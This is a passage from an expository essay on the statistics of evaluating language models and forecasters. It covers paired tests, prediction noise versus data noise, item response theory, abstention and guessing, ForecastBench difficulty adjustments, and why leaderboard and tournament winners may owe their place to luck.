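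Pairing can save more items when one model is a modified copy of the other. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between models and compressed versions that take up less memory. Pairing cut the number of items needed to show that two versions were equivalent by a factor of about 4 overall, and by nearly 15 on one benchmark. The number needed depended on how often compression changed whether an answer was right, not on how hard the questions were. This typically happened on 14% of items in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, but only 5% in GPQA, a harder science benchmark, so MMLU needed almost three times as many items. Pairing also helps detect harm from compression. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paired test showed that a fall in accuracy of just 0.79 percentage points was very unlikely to be chance.

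Pairing requires each model's results on individual items, which published scores often leave out. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none included item-level results for the relevant tasks. Without those results, a reader must use the unpaired calculation and will miss differences that the developer could have detected.

Researchers can also easily apply the saving twice. In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.3. A paired test needs 1,028 items to detect that gap. But three widely used formulas and calculators give a number of items per model that accounts for only one model's variance. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation to adjust for pairing gives 515, about half the items required.

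### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

So far, each model has given one answer per item. But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Miller's formula separates this from the luck of which questions are on the test:

n = 7.84 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

The term ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' average scores, where each average is taken over unlimited attempts at an item. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances from sampling an answer, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each model gives per item. More answers per item reduce the contribution of σ_A² and σ_B² but not that of ω², while more items reduce all three contributions.

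In Miller's worked example, the goal is to detect a gap of 3 percentage points, with ω² set to 1/9 and no noise from sampling. The formula gives 969 items, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. But Miller assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, so ω² should be 1/12, not 1/9, which gives about 727 items. A minimum of 1,000 is still reasonable as a round figure, but many comparisons need far more, as the running example shows.

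In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from sampling answers, across more than 100,000 pairs of models. Prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth as large when two training runs that started from the same model were compared on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

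HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. Wang estimated how far apart two typical models' scores on it must be for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, when each model solves about half the problems.

| | One answer per item | Averaged over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 11 points | 8 points |
| Same items for both models | 8 points | 2–4 points |

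Pairing and averaging each do little on their own to reduce the gap needed for significance, but together they cut it to between a fifth and about a third of its original size. Reducing it from 8 points to between 2 and 4 by adding problems would take 4 to 16 times as many problems. These gaps are only just significant, so a true gap of that size would reach significance in about half of tests. For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times as large.

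Wang also found that, with one answer per item, the variance of the paired difference in accuracy is roughly a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of either model. That is half the unpaired variance, which is consistent with Kotawala's median saving of 2.15. For two models near 50%, this approximation implies that detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,200 items. The approximation fails on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than chance. Wang measured only correctness, so scores that include abstentions may behave differently.

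### When repeated answers can replace more items

Whether repeated answers help in the running example depends on what the 0.3 chance of a correct guess means. If the guessing model always gives the same answer to a given item, and 30% of those answers are right, asking again adds no information. All of the variance of 0.46 is then data noise, and the test needs 90 items however often the models answer.

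The other possibility is that each attempt at an obscure item has a 0.3 chance of being right. If familiar items work the same way, with a 0.9 chance on each attempt, the two models will sometimes get different results on those too. With one answer per item, the variance rises to 0.82 and the test needs about 160 items. Only 0.04 of that variance is data noise, so averaging ten answers per item reduces the total to about 0.12 and the number of items needed to about 23. Each model then has to produce about 230 replies instead of 160.

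Real models lie between these extremes. The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't make a test more precise, and Miller advises against lowering it for that purpose. A lower temperature can turn an item that a model gets right 60% of the time into one that it always gets right, which hides the randomness instead of averaging it out.

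Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much less benefit from repetition. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and found that even unlimited repetition would narrow the error bars on a typical model's score by only 14%, and by 23% at most. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise attributes about 80% of the variance in MMLU scores to the choice of items and recommends spending a fixed budget on more items first.

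These results concern a single model's score, while Wang's concern the difference between two models' scores. A single model's score depends heavily on how hard the items are, and repetition can't change that. Pairing removes much of this variation and leaves mostly prediction noise, which repetition reduces. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, which leaves less randomness to average out than the temperatures of 0.7 to 1 at which Wang found more prediction noise.

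The best number of repeats also depends on cost. Zhou and colleagues derive a rule for a single model that carries over to a paired comparison:

K* = √[(prediction variance/data variance) × (cost of an item/cost of an answer)]

In a paired comparison, the cost of an answer covers one reply from each model. For the single-model scores that Zhou and colleagues measured, collecting more than one answer per item becomes worthwhile when a new item costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five answers per item are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Wang's results for MATH500 suggest that the prediction variance in paired comparisons is four times the data variance. If so, five answers per item are best when an item costs about six times as much as an answer. When items are free, one answer per item is always best.

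Averaging over repeated answers can also make a very small difference between models statistically significant. Wang describes two models, one that gets each true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. With enough repeated answers, an evaluator can be sure that the second is better, even on 100 questions. Yet both models would get every question right if they answered each one many times and went with the majority answer. An evaluator measuring abstention could likewise establish a difference in average score that no user would notice in single replies, so evaluators should decide beforehand how large a difference matters.

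## How item difficulty changes the number of items needed

Item difficulty changes the chance that a guess is right, and so changes how many items the test needs. In the running example, the familiar items don't help distinguish calibrated abstention from lucky guessing. Among the gambled items, those the model is least likely to get right give the strongest evidence against guessing.

### Which items separate two policies

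Under the net score, a guess with a 0.1 chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average, and an exact test reaches 80% power with only 12 such gambled items. It needs 41 at a 0.3 chance and 776 at 0.45. Separating two policies takes more items when the chance is near the threshold, but a wrong decision on any one of those items loses little, since a guess at 0.45 loses only 0.1 points on average.

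Items well above the threshold show whether a model is too cautious. A model that declines items it would get right 90% of the time gives up 0.8 points on each, and 12 items are again enough to detect this. But the evaluator needs to know what the model would have answered. In the running example, the guessing model provides those answers. With a single real model, the evaluator can rerun the test and tell the model to guess.

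A mixture of difficulties can hide both excessive guessing and excessive caution. Suppose a model declines 100 items, and its best answer has a 0.3 chance of being right on half of them and a 0.7 chance on the other half. If it answered all 100, it would average 50 right and 50 wrong, for a net score of zero, the same as for declining them all. Adding more items in the same mix would not separate those two policies, yet a calibrated model would answer only the easier half and gain 20 points on average. An evaluator who analysed the halves separately could detect the excessive caution with about 41 of the easier items. But the evaluator must sort the items by something other than the answers being tested, or items will count as hard because the model happened to get them wrong.

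### Item response theory

Educational testers use item response theory to estimate the ability of test-takers and the properties of items together. In its three-parameter version, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ gets an item right is

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is on the same scale as ability. The discrimination a determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing floor c is the chance of success for someone with no relevant knowledge, which is about 0.25 on a question with four equally plausible options.

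The item's information about ability is

I = a² × [(1 − P)/P] × [(P − c)/(1 − c)]²

The standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information, so halving the information per item doubles the number of items needed to reach the same standard error. The table below shows the effect of a guessing floor when a = 1.

| Item | Chance right, no floor | Information, no floor | Chance right, floor of 0.25 | Information, floor of 0.25 |
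|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (b = θ + 2.2) | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.021 |
| Matched to ability (b = θ) | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.150 |
| Easy (b = θ − 2.2) | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.925 | 0.066 |

The floor removes 77% of the hard item's information, so an evaluator would need more than four times as many hard items to measure ability as precisely as without the floor. The easy item loses only 27%. In general, the floor multiplies the information by (P − c)/P, which is small when guessing accounts for most of the correct answers.

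Multiple-choice options also make guessing harder to detect. With four options and the net score, a blind guess is right with probability 0.25, and an exact test needs about 30 gambled items. With two options, a blind guess breaks even, so the evaluator can't show that guessing was a mistake, however many items they use. They would have to raise the threshold or ask for written answers.

The items that best measure a model's knowledge can be the least useful for judging its abstention. Without a guessing floor, an item gives the most information about ability when the chance of success is 0.5, which is also the threshold where answering and abstaining have the same expected net score. However, an estimated chance of 0.5 can be misleading because it is an average over items of a given difficulty. A model might be certain of half of those items and know nothing about the rest, in which case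 they would be very useful for judging when it chooses to abstain.

### What choosing items can save

Many benchmark items do little to distinguish between the models tested on them. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six open Qwen3 models of increasing size each question 20 times. On 61.93% of the items in PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, fitted accuracy did not rise from the weakest model to the strongest. If those items add nothing to a comparison of the models' knowledge, an evaluator could drop them and use only about 38% as many items.

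Hu and colleagues used the responses to select items. On a measure of how well items separate models, their selection scored an average of 17.9% higher than the best competing method on each benchmark. This doesn't mean a test needs 17.9% fewer items. Because they used the same Qwen3 models to select the items and to evaluate the selection, the gain could be smaller for other models. They note that two earlier projects, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, use item response theory to make evaluation cheaper.

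Dropping items this way could weaken a test of abstention. Accuracy can stay flat because every model knows the answer or because none does. Items that no model can answer don't help compare knowledge, but a guessing model loses the most points on them.

### Adapting the theory to forecasts

Forecasting researchers have had to adapt item response theory, because a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one. The sample-size formula gives about 165 questions. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0) over all questions, so a lower score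 is better.

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, built the Brier score into item response theory. They rounded each forecast to one of six values and estimated a difficulty and a discrimination for each event. A forecaster's estimated expertise depends on a sum of Brier scores that gives more weight to events that discriminate better. They tested the method on 241 forecasters and 157 events from the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament on geopolitical questions. The average expertise of its "superforecasters", whom the project had selected as the top 2% each year, was 2.09 standard deviations above that of the other forecasters. The gap in raw Brier scores was 1.55 standard deviations.

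The gain in predicting later scores was smaller. Among 130 forecasters who continued for a fourth year, the expertise estimates explained 39% of the variation in that year's Brier scores, compared with 37% for earlier Brier scores. The two together explained 41%. Most of these forecasters had already answered well over a hundred questions, so weighting events may help more on a short test.

A difficult item gives little evidence about who forecasts better if its outcome surprises good and bad forecasters alike. The 22 events that the model fitted poorly had an average discrimination of 0.3, compared with 2.29 for all events. They were disproportionately events in which the status quo changed.

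Bo and colleagues contrast their model with a 2016 model by Merkle and colleagues. In that model, an event can become easier as its resolution date approaches, but expertise isn't linked to the scoring rule that the forecasters were trying to satisfy. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) write in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that a 2021 version by Himmelstein and colleagues uses Brier scores transformed to follow a roughly normal distribution, and that such models can adjust for confounding factors like when a forecaster made a prediction.

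All these statistical models require enough test-takers to estimate item properties. The conference slides for *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* report that item estimates made a month apart were reasonably stable, but only with discrimination fixed at the same value for every item, because estimating it reliably required a larger sample. The need for enough test-takers is a serious limitation when evaluating language models, because evaluators often compare only a handful.

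### How much of a score depends on the question

*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, November 2026) gave seven models 40 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Manifold, with a briefing on each. It attributed 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model. The remaining 14.3% includes cases where a model did unusually well or badly on a particular question.

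The 0.5% is a rough estimate. Jenkins and Cardei warn that seven models are barely enough to identify the model's share, and they don't generalize from it to other leaderboards. They also tested two other sets of 40 questions, with briefings written by a model that knew the outcomes. The question accounted for 77% of the variance and the model for 3.2% in one set, compared with 61% and 7.5% in the other. The shares also depend on which models are in the panel, and adding a much weaker one would raise the model's share.

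*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of 12 versions of forecasting systems, which made five attempts at each of 400 questions. The question accounted for 62.2% of the variance and the system for 2.7%. The other 35.1% includes random differences between attempts.

A paired comparison removes the variation that comes from the question. An unpaired comparison would need about seven times as many questions for each model based on Jenkins and Cardei's figures, and nearly three times as many based on Murphy's.

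Even a paired test needs many questions when the models are so similar. If the 0.5% estimate is right, two models from Jenkins and Cardei's panel would typically differ by about a tenth of the standard deviation of individual scores. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 220 questions if both models answered the same ones, far more than the 40 in the study. If each model answered separate questions, it would take about 1,560 per model.

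Tournaments between people and models face the same problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round of a competition on the forecasting site Metaculus. That lead was tiny compared with the variation between questions, and the p-value was 0.935.

### Comparing models that answered different questions

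Evaluators can't pair scores when two models have no questions in common. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, releases 500 new questions every two weeks, so models that enter at different times face different questions, which can skew the gap between their scores. For example, Murphy's system scored 73.3 across two batches of questions on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Grok 4.20 scored 70.5 but had forecasts for only the first batch. Murphy's system scored 71.9 on that batch, so half of the apparent 2.8-point gap came from its higher score on the second batch.

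ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, October 2025). For questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the estimate is the Brier score of the market's forecast. For questions generated from datasets, such as economic statistics, ForecastBench estimates difficulty by fitting a model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect.

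Other benchmarks make similar adjustments. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score of all systems on the question, so the result depends on which systems answered it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the market price as a reference because the same event may be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost certain a few hours before it resolves.

The superforecasters' results on ForecastBench's market questions illustrate how the adjustment works. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 resolved questions. Subtracting the market's score of 0.1003 on the same questions gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds back the average difficulty of its whole pool of market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the total of 0.0596 to a Brier Index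 of 75.6.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that this is not a direct comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and newer models have answered entirely different questions. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the company calls the adjustment a serious attempt to solve the problem but says the comparison is still partly extrapolated. Bastani and colleagues had already acknowledged that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the estimate of their relative performance depended entirely on models in between.

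The dispute became more important in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute acknowledged that the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time" and planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for the autumn. Good Judgment repeated its objection in *Not So Fast*.

The objection is strongest for dataset questions, where the adjustment relies on forecasters who answered overlapping sets. Suppose an evaluator compares forecasters A and B on one set of questions and B and C on another, then adds the two score gaps to compare A with C. The sampling variances of the gaps add. If the variances are equal, each comparison needs twice as many questions to match the precision of a direct comparison between A and C. Each comparison in a longer chain needs proportionally more questions.

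Market questions avoid this chain, but the adjustment can still favour models that answer harder questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score is 0.10 higher on a question, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore gives forecasters too much credit on questions where the market does poorly. When Dominus corrected for the superforecasters' mix of questions, their adjusted score barely changed, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Dominus also reports that in the institute's simulations, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores, which supports making some adjustment.

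Abstention creates the same problem within a single test, because models answer different items. In the running example, the calibrated model gets 90% of its answers right and the guessing model 60%, although they have the same knowledge. Comparing them only on the familiar items, where both score 90%, removes the apparent difference in knowledge. But it also removes the calibrated model's credit for declining the obscure items, so an evaluator who wants to measure how well models select which items to answer should not make this adjustment.

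### Questions that have no answer

Unanswerable questions are the extreme case of difficulty. Every attempt at one is an error, so a model can't guess correctly by luck and should abstain at any threshold above zero.

If a model attempts none of 300 independent items, its true attempt rate on such questions is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At a true rate of q, the chance of seeing no attempts is (1 − q)^300, which falls to 5% when q is about 1%. A single attempt would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The limit applies only to questions like those on the test, and 300 variations on one template would give much weaker evidence.

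AbstentionBench has 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing information and answers that nobody knows. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on it and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Those models are now old, so the result may not describe current ones.

Recognizing an impossible question is a different skill from judging whether an answer is likely to be right. A model can learn to notice that a question omits a dog's weight and still invent a date whenever it is asked for an obscure person's birthday. If both models in the running example recognized all 300 unanswerable questions, they would get the same score despite their different policies. A model that never answers would also pass. An evaluator therefore also needs answerable questions, including some that the model is likely to get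 wrong.

### The hard-easy effect

The choice of items can make the same model look overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. If an evaluator keeps all 30 wrong answers but only 20 of the correct ones, the model is right on 40% of the remaining items and appears overconfident by 30 percentage points. Its net score on them is −0.20, so it looks like a reckless guesser, even though answering was the right policy when it saw the questions. If the evaluator instead drops 20 of the wrong answers, the model is right on 87.5% and appears underconfident. Selecting more items in the same way would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

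People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) review evidence in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* that some reported overconfidence comes from researchers choosing too many tricky questions. This overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers sample questions at random from a natural environment.

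Item selection doesn't explain all overconfidence, however. Winman and colleagues designed their own questions to be representative and tested 213 people in Sweden. Participants who were good with numbers weren't overconfident on average, but those who were less good with numbers still were.

A benchmark builder who keeps only the questions that current models get wrong risks creating the same illusion. A random sample of users' questions avoids it, but may contain few obscure items and so need to be larger. An evaluator can instead include more hard questions and report results separately for each difficulty level, as long as the sorting doesn't depend on which answers turned out to be wrong. *Evolving with Open Worlds*, for example, sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by how uncertain the systems' average forecast is, which doesn't require knowing the outcome.

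## Why the winner among many entrants may only be lucky

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator chose two models before seeing any results. Leaderboard readers instead look at whichever model came first, possibly through luck. Forecasting researchers know this problem well, since their tournaments can have hundreds of entrants and only about 100 questions.

### Luck and skill in the Brier score

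MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, splits the Brier score on a single question into three parts. If p is the true probability of the event, q is the forecast, and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(X − p) + (q − p)²

MacKay reverses the signs so that higher scores are better. The term p(1 − p) is the same for everyone who answers the question. The term (q − p)² measures skill, since it is zero for a perfect forecaster and grows with the forecast's error. The middle term is luck, which averages zero but depends on the outcome of any one question.

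The skill term is usually small because it is a square. If the true probability is 0.5, a forecast of 0.6 worsens the score by an average of 0.01 per question, while the luck term has a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.01, which equals the average loss from the error. A forecaster who is always off by 0.1 therefore beats one who always gives the true probability about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400.

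In this example, the perfect forecaster always says 0.5 and so always scores 0.25. The one who says 0.6 wins if more than 55% of the events happen. The true rate is five percentage points below that break-even point, so detecting the difference takes about 780 questions, the same number of gambled items needed for guesses at 0.45 under the net score.

When two people answer the same questions, the gap between their scores measures their relative skill even if nobody knows the true probabilities, because the p(1 − p) term cancels. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) calls this a key insight that isn't widely known, and adds that estimating one person's absolute error is much harder.

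MacKay shows that, for two real forecasters, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores is at most δ/√N, where N is the number of questions and δ is the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts (earlier, δ was the lead per item). If their forecasts differ by about 0.1 over 100 questions, the standard deviation is at most about 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck.

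MacKay's department at the University of York ran a forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay won by 0.002 points per match, ahead of a head of department who had copied bookmakers' odds. If their forecasts differed by about 0.1, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores could be as high as about 0.0125, six times the winning margin. A lead of 0.002 would become convincing only after about 10,000 matches, when that limit would fall to 0.001. MacKay accepts that the win was probably luck, and estimates that the top 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked only to within three to five places.

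### Three hundred forecasters

A large field makes the winner even harder to trust. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019; published in *The American Statistician* in 2021), Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions. The true probabilities were 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with ten questions at each. On each question, a contestant with an error of 0.1 gave a forecast that was either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, at random, with forecasts kept between 0 and 1.

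When only two contestants competed, the more accurate one usually won.

| Difference between the two contestants' errors | How often the more accurate one won |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73–78% |
| 0.10 | 87–92% |
| 0.15 | 95–97% |
| 0.20 | 99% |

Aldous then entered 300 contestants with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, with an error of about 0.1. The few most accurate contestants never won, even though the two-person results suggest that someone near the top should win.

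The best contestants make almost identical forecasts, so their scores are almost identical too, as if they were a single entrant. Contestants with larger errors score worse on average, but their scores vary more, and there are many of them. A few will have erred mostly in the direction of what later happened, and they can outscore the best contestants by luck.

Aldous illustrates this with a simpler tournament in which all 100 true probabilities are 0.5. A perfect forecaster's total score is then always 25, and lower is better. For a contestant with error e whose luck is z standard deviations better than average, the total is approximately

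25 + 100e² − 10ez

A contestant's error worsens the expected score in proportion to its square, but the possible gain from luck grows only in proportion to the error itself, so a small error does little harm and still leaves room for luck. Among contestants with luck of z standard deviations, the best (lowest) score goes to the one whose error is z/20. With luck of two standard deviations, that means an error of 0.1 and a score of 24, and with three, an error of 0.15 and a score of 22.75. Aldous estimates a winning score of around 23, and would not be surprised if it came from the 100th or 200th best forecaster.

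More questions help, but slowly. With N questions and z standard deviations of luck, the error that benefits most from luck is z/(2√N), so quadrupling the number of questions halves it. At z = 2, it would take about 10,000 questions to bring that error down to 0.01, roughly the error of the tenth-best contestant.

The result also depends on some contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, the more accurate contestants soon became more likely to win, though their advantage was smaller than one might guess. In a version where each contestant's error varied in size from question to question, luck had an even stronger effect.

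Aldous is more worried about the assumption that contestants' errors are independent, because people who rely on the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose that in the simpler tournament all 300 contestants err in the same direction on every question, and so have the same luck. Half the time, the outcomes go against them and the perfect forecaster wins. Otherwise, the winner is the contestant whose error is closest to z/20. Overall, the winner is among the 50 most accurate about 84% of the time.

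The finding that the best forecasters never win depends on errors being independent across forecasters, but the winner is often not the best forecaster even when everyone errs together. Real tournaments probably fall between these extremes.

### Twenty guessing models

A benchmark leaderboard has the same weakness. In the running example, the guessing model outscores the calibrated one on a 50-item test with probability 1.7%. Suppose 20 guessing models enter, all with the same knowledge, and each guesses independently on the 25 gambled items. The probability that at least one beats the calibrated model is 1 − (1 − 0.0175)^20, or about 30%.

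| Chance that a guess is right | Items in the test | One guessing model finishes ahead | At least one of 20 finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50 | 1.7% | 30% |
| 0.30 | 200 | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 0.45 | 50 | 31% | 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 200 | 13% | 94% |

If guesses have a 0.3 chance of being right, a guessing model is very unlikely to top a leaderboard based on 200 items. If they have a 0.45 chance, a guessing model will almost certainly come first even with 200 items, and it would take about 1,500 items to reduce the probability of this to 5%.

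These figures assume independent guesses, but models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes. If all 20 guessing models gave identical answers, the chance that any of them finished ahead of the calibrated one would fall back to 1.7%. If they formed four families with identical answers within each family, it would be about 7%. However, identical models also get lucky together, so all 20 finishing ahead could look like strong evidence for guessing even though it reflected only one lucky set of answers.

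Significance tests have the same problem unless the evaluator corrects for the number of comparisons. Suppose each guess has a 0.5 chance of being right, so that guessing doesn't change the average net score. With 25 gambled items and the usual 5% cutoff, one guessing model will look significantly better than the calibrated model about 2% of the time. At least one of 20 independent guessing models will do so about 35% of the time.

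The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% cutoff by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, the cutoff for each test is 0.25%. On 25 gambled items, that requires a split of at least 21 to 4, instead of 18 to 7. The correction makes lucky models less likely to look significantly better, but it also makes bad guessing harder to detect. When guesses have a 0.3 chance of being right, the power of each comparison drops from 51% to 9%.

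Restoring 80% power takes about 170 items, up from 90. For guesses at 0.45, it takes about 2,970, up from 1,560. The number of items needed then grows slowly as more models are compared. Comparing all 21 models with one another takes 210 comparisons, each of which needs about 2.6 times as many items as a single planned comparison.

The Bonferroni correction works whether or not the guesses are independent, but it is stricter than necessary when models make similar guesses. An evaluator can instead resample the items many times, keeping all the models' answers to each item together, and record how large the biggest lead would be through luck alone. The evaluator can also pick the winner on one set of items and test it on a new set. The second test has only one candidate, so it needs no correction for the original number of entrants.

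### Evidence that skill persists

The Good Judgment Project tested its best forecasters on new questions. After each season, it chose the top 2% as superforecasters. Seasons generally lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. Because the project took the top 2% instead of a single winner, one person's luck mattered less. Aldous quotes a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row. If they had only been lucky, they should have fallen back to average in the next season. However, the project had also put them in elite teams, which may have helped them stay accurate.

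Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared accuracy in one season with accuracy in the next for a broader group of the project's forecasters. They found correlations of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71, an average of 0.70, in samples of 270, 209 and 511 forecasters. Each forecaster had at least five scored questions in the earlier season and at least five forecasts with written explanations in the later one. A forecaster's past accuracy had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast, so the result on one question is weak evidence of skill.

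The 0.70 correlation between seasons may overstate how much skill persists. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each forecaster's average score by the share of questions they answered, so a stable habit of answering many questions could also raise the correlation. Even if skill alone produced it, a correlation of 0.70 would imply that top scores include some luck. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in one season, and a correlation of 0.70 predicts that they would average about 1.7 in the next.

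A tournament's winner may be lucky even when skill persists from one tournament to the next. In Aldous's simpler tournament, with independent errors spread from 0 to 0.3, differences in skill contribute 7.2 to the variance of the total scores, and luck contributes 3. The correlation between two such tournaments would be 7.2/10.2, or about 0.71, almost the same as Karvetski and colleagues found. Yet the winner would rarely be one of the 50 most accurate contestants. A season of 100 questions can sort forecasters into broad groups without showing who is best.

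### Why a prize for first place rewards gambling

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. But coming first takes an exceptional score. Witkowski, Freeman and Vaughan (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters can often improve their chances of winning a single prize by making their forecasts more extreme.

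In Aldous's simpler tournament, a perfect forecaster who reports 0.5 every time scores 25, so they can't win if winning takes a score of 23 or lower. Moving each forecast 0.15 up or down at random worsens the expected score to 27.25 but gives the forecaster about a 0.2% chance of reaching 23.

Contestants can also adjust their forecasts to the standings. MacKay expects people in second or third place to forecast more boldly near the end, hoping to overtake the leader. When MacKay was leading the World Cup tournament with a few games left, caution was the better strategy, and MacKay's adjusted forecasts for those games nearly matched the bookmakers'. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance, which stops people reacting to the standings but doesn't remove the advantage of extreme forecasts that Witkowski and colleagues describe.

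Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, estimated how much a perfect forecaster could gain by being dishonest in a tournament with 30 other players and only five questions. Honest forecasts put this player in the top three 13.46% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less. Each estimate came from 5,000 simulations and had a standard error of about half a percentage point. The gains are probably a little overstated, because they tried many distortions and reported the best, which may itself have been lucky.

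Adding questions doesn't help if one event affects them all. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that had to forecast 2025 political and economic events in September 2024. Many of the answers depended on who would win the US presidential election.

Suppose the two candidates were equally likely to win, and each question had an 80% chance of a "yes" if the first won and a 20% chance if the second did. An honest forecast is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 on every question. A system that assumes the first candidate will win and always says 80% averages 0.16 if that candidate wins and 0.52 otherwise. Its expected score is much worse, at 0.34, but on a long test it beats the honest system about half the time, and adding more questions about the same year won't change that.

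People do gamble this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring answers to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible. They say it is unclear whether language models do the same, because models' forecasts aren't very consistent with one another. But a model can benefit from luck without gambling deliberately. If many models have different biases, the one whose bias happens to match events will rank first, and its score will overstate its ability. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with different forecast dates as well as different outcomes, so that a major event like an election affects only one of them.

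A prize for first place makes the error penalty less effective at encouraging abstention. Under the net score, a developer who only cares about beating the calibrated model on 50 items would do better to guess with a 0.45 chance of being right than to abstain, even though guessing loses points on average. Submitting 20 versions and publishing the best score would have a similar effect, even if no version was designed to gamble.

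### How AI forecasting tournaments test significance

Metaculus takes several precautions against luck in its tournaments for AI forecasting bots. In spring 2026, when 173 bots competed on 297 questions, it ranked them by total score instead of average score so that a bot couldn't reach the top through a few lucky forecasts. Two bots that had answered only 51 and 137 questions would have been in the top five by average score.

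Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten leading bots with those of ten professional forecasters. It chose the bots by their results on questions that only bots had answered, then tested both teams on 99 other questions, which kept selection separate from testing. The bot team finished 1.25 points per question behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead and a one-sided p-value of 0.247. The width of the interval implies that the test could reliably detect only a lead of about 5 points or more.

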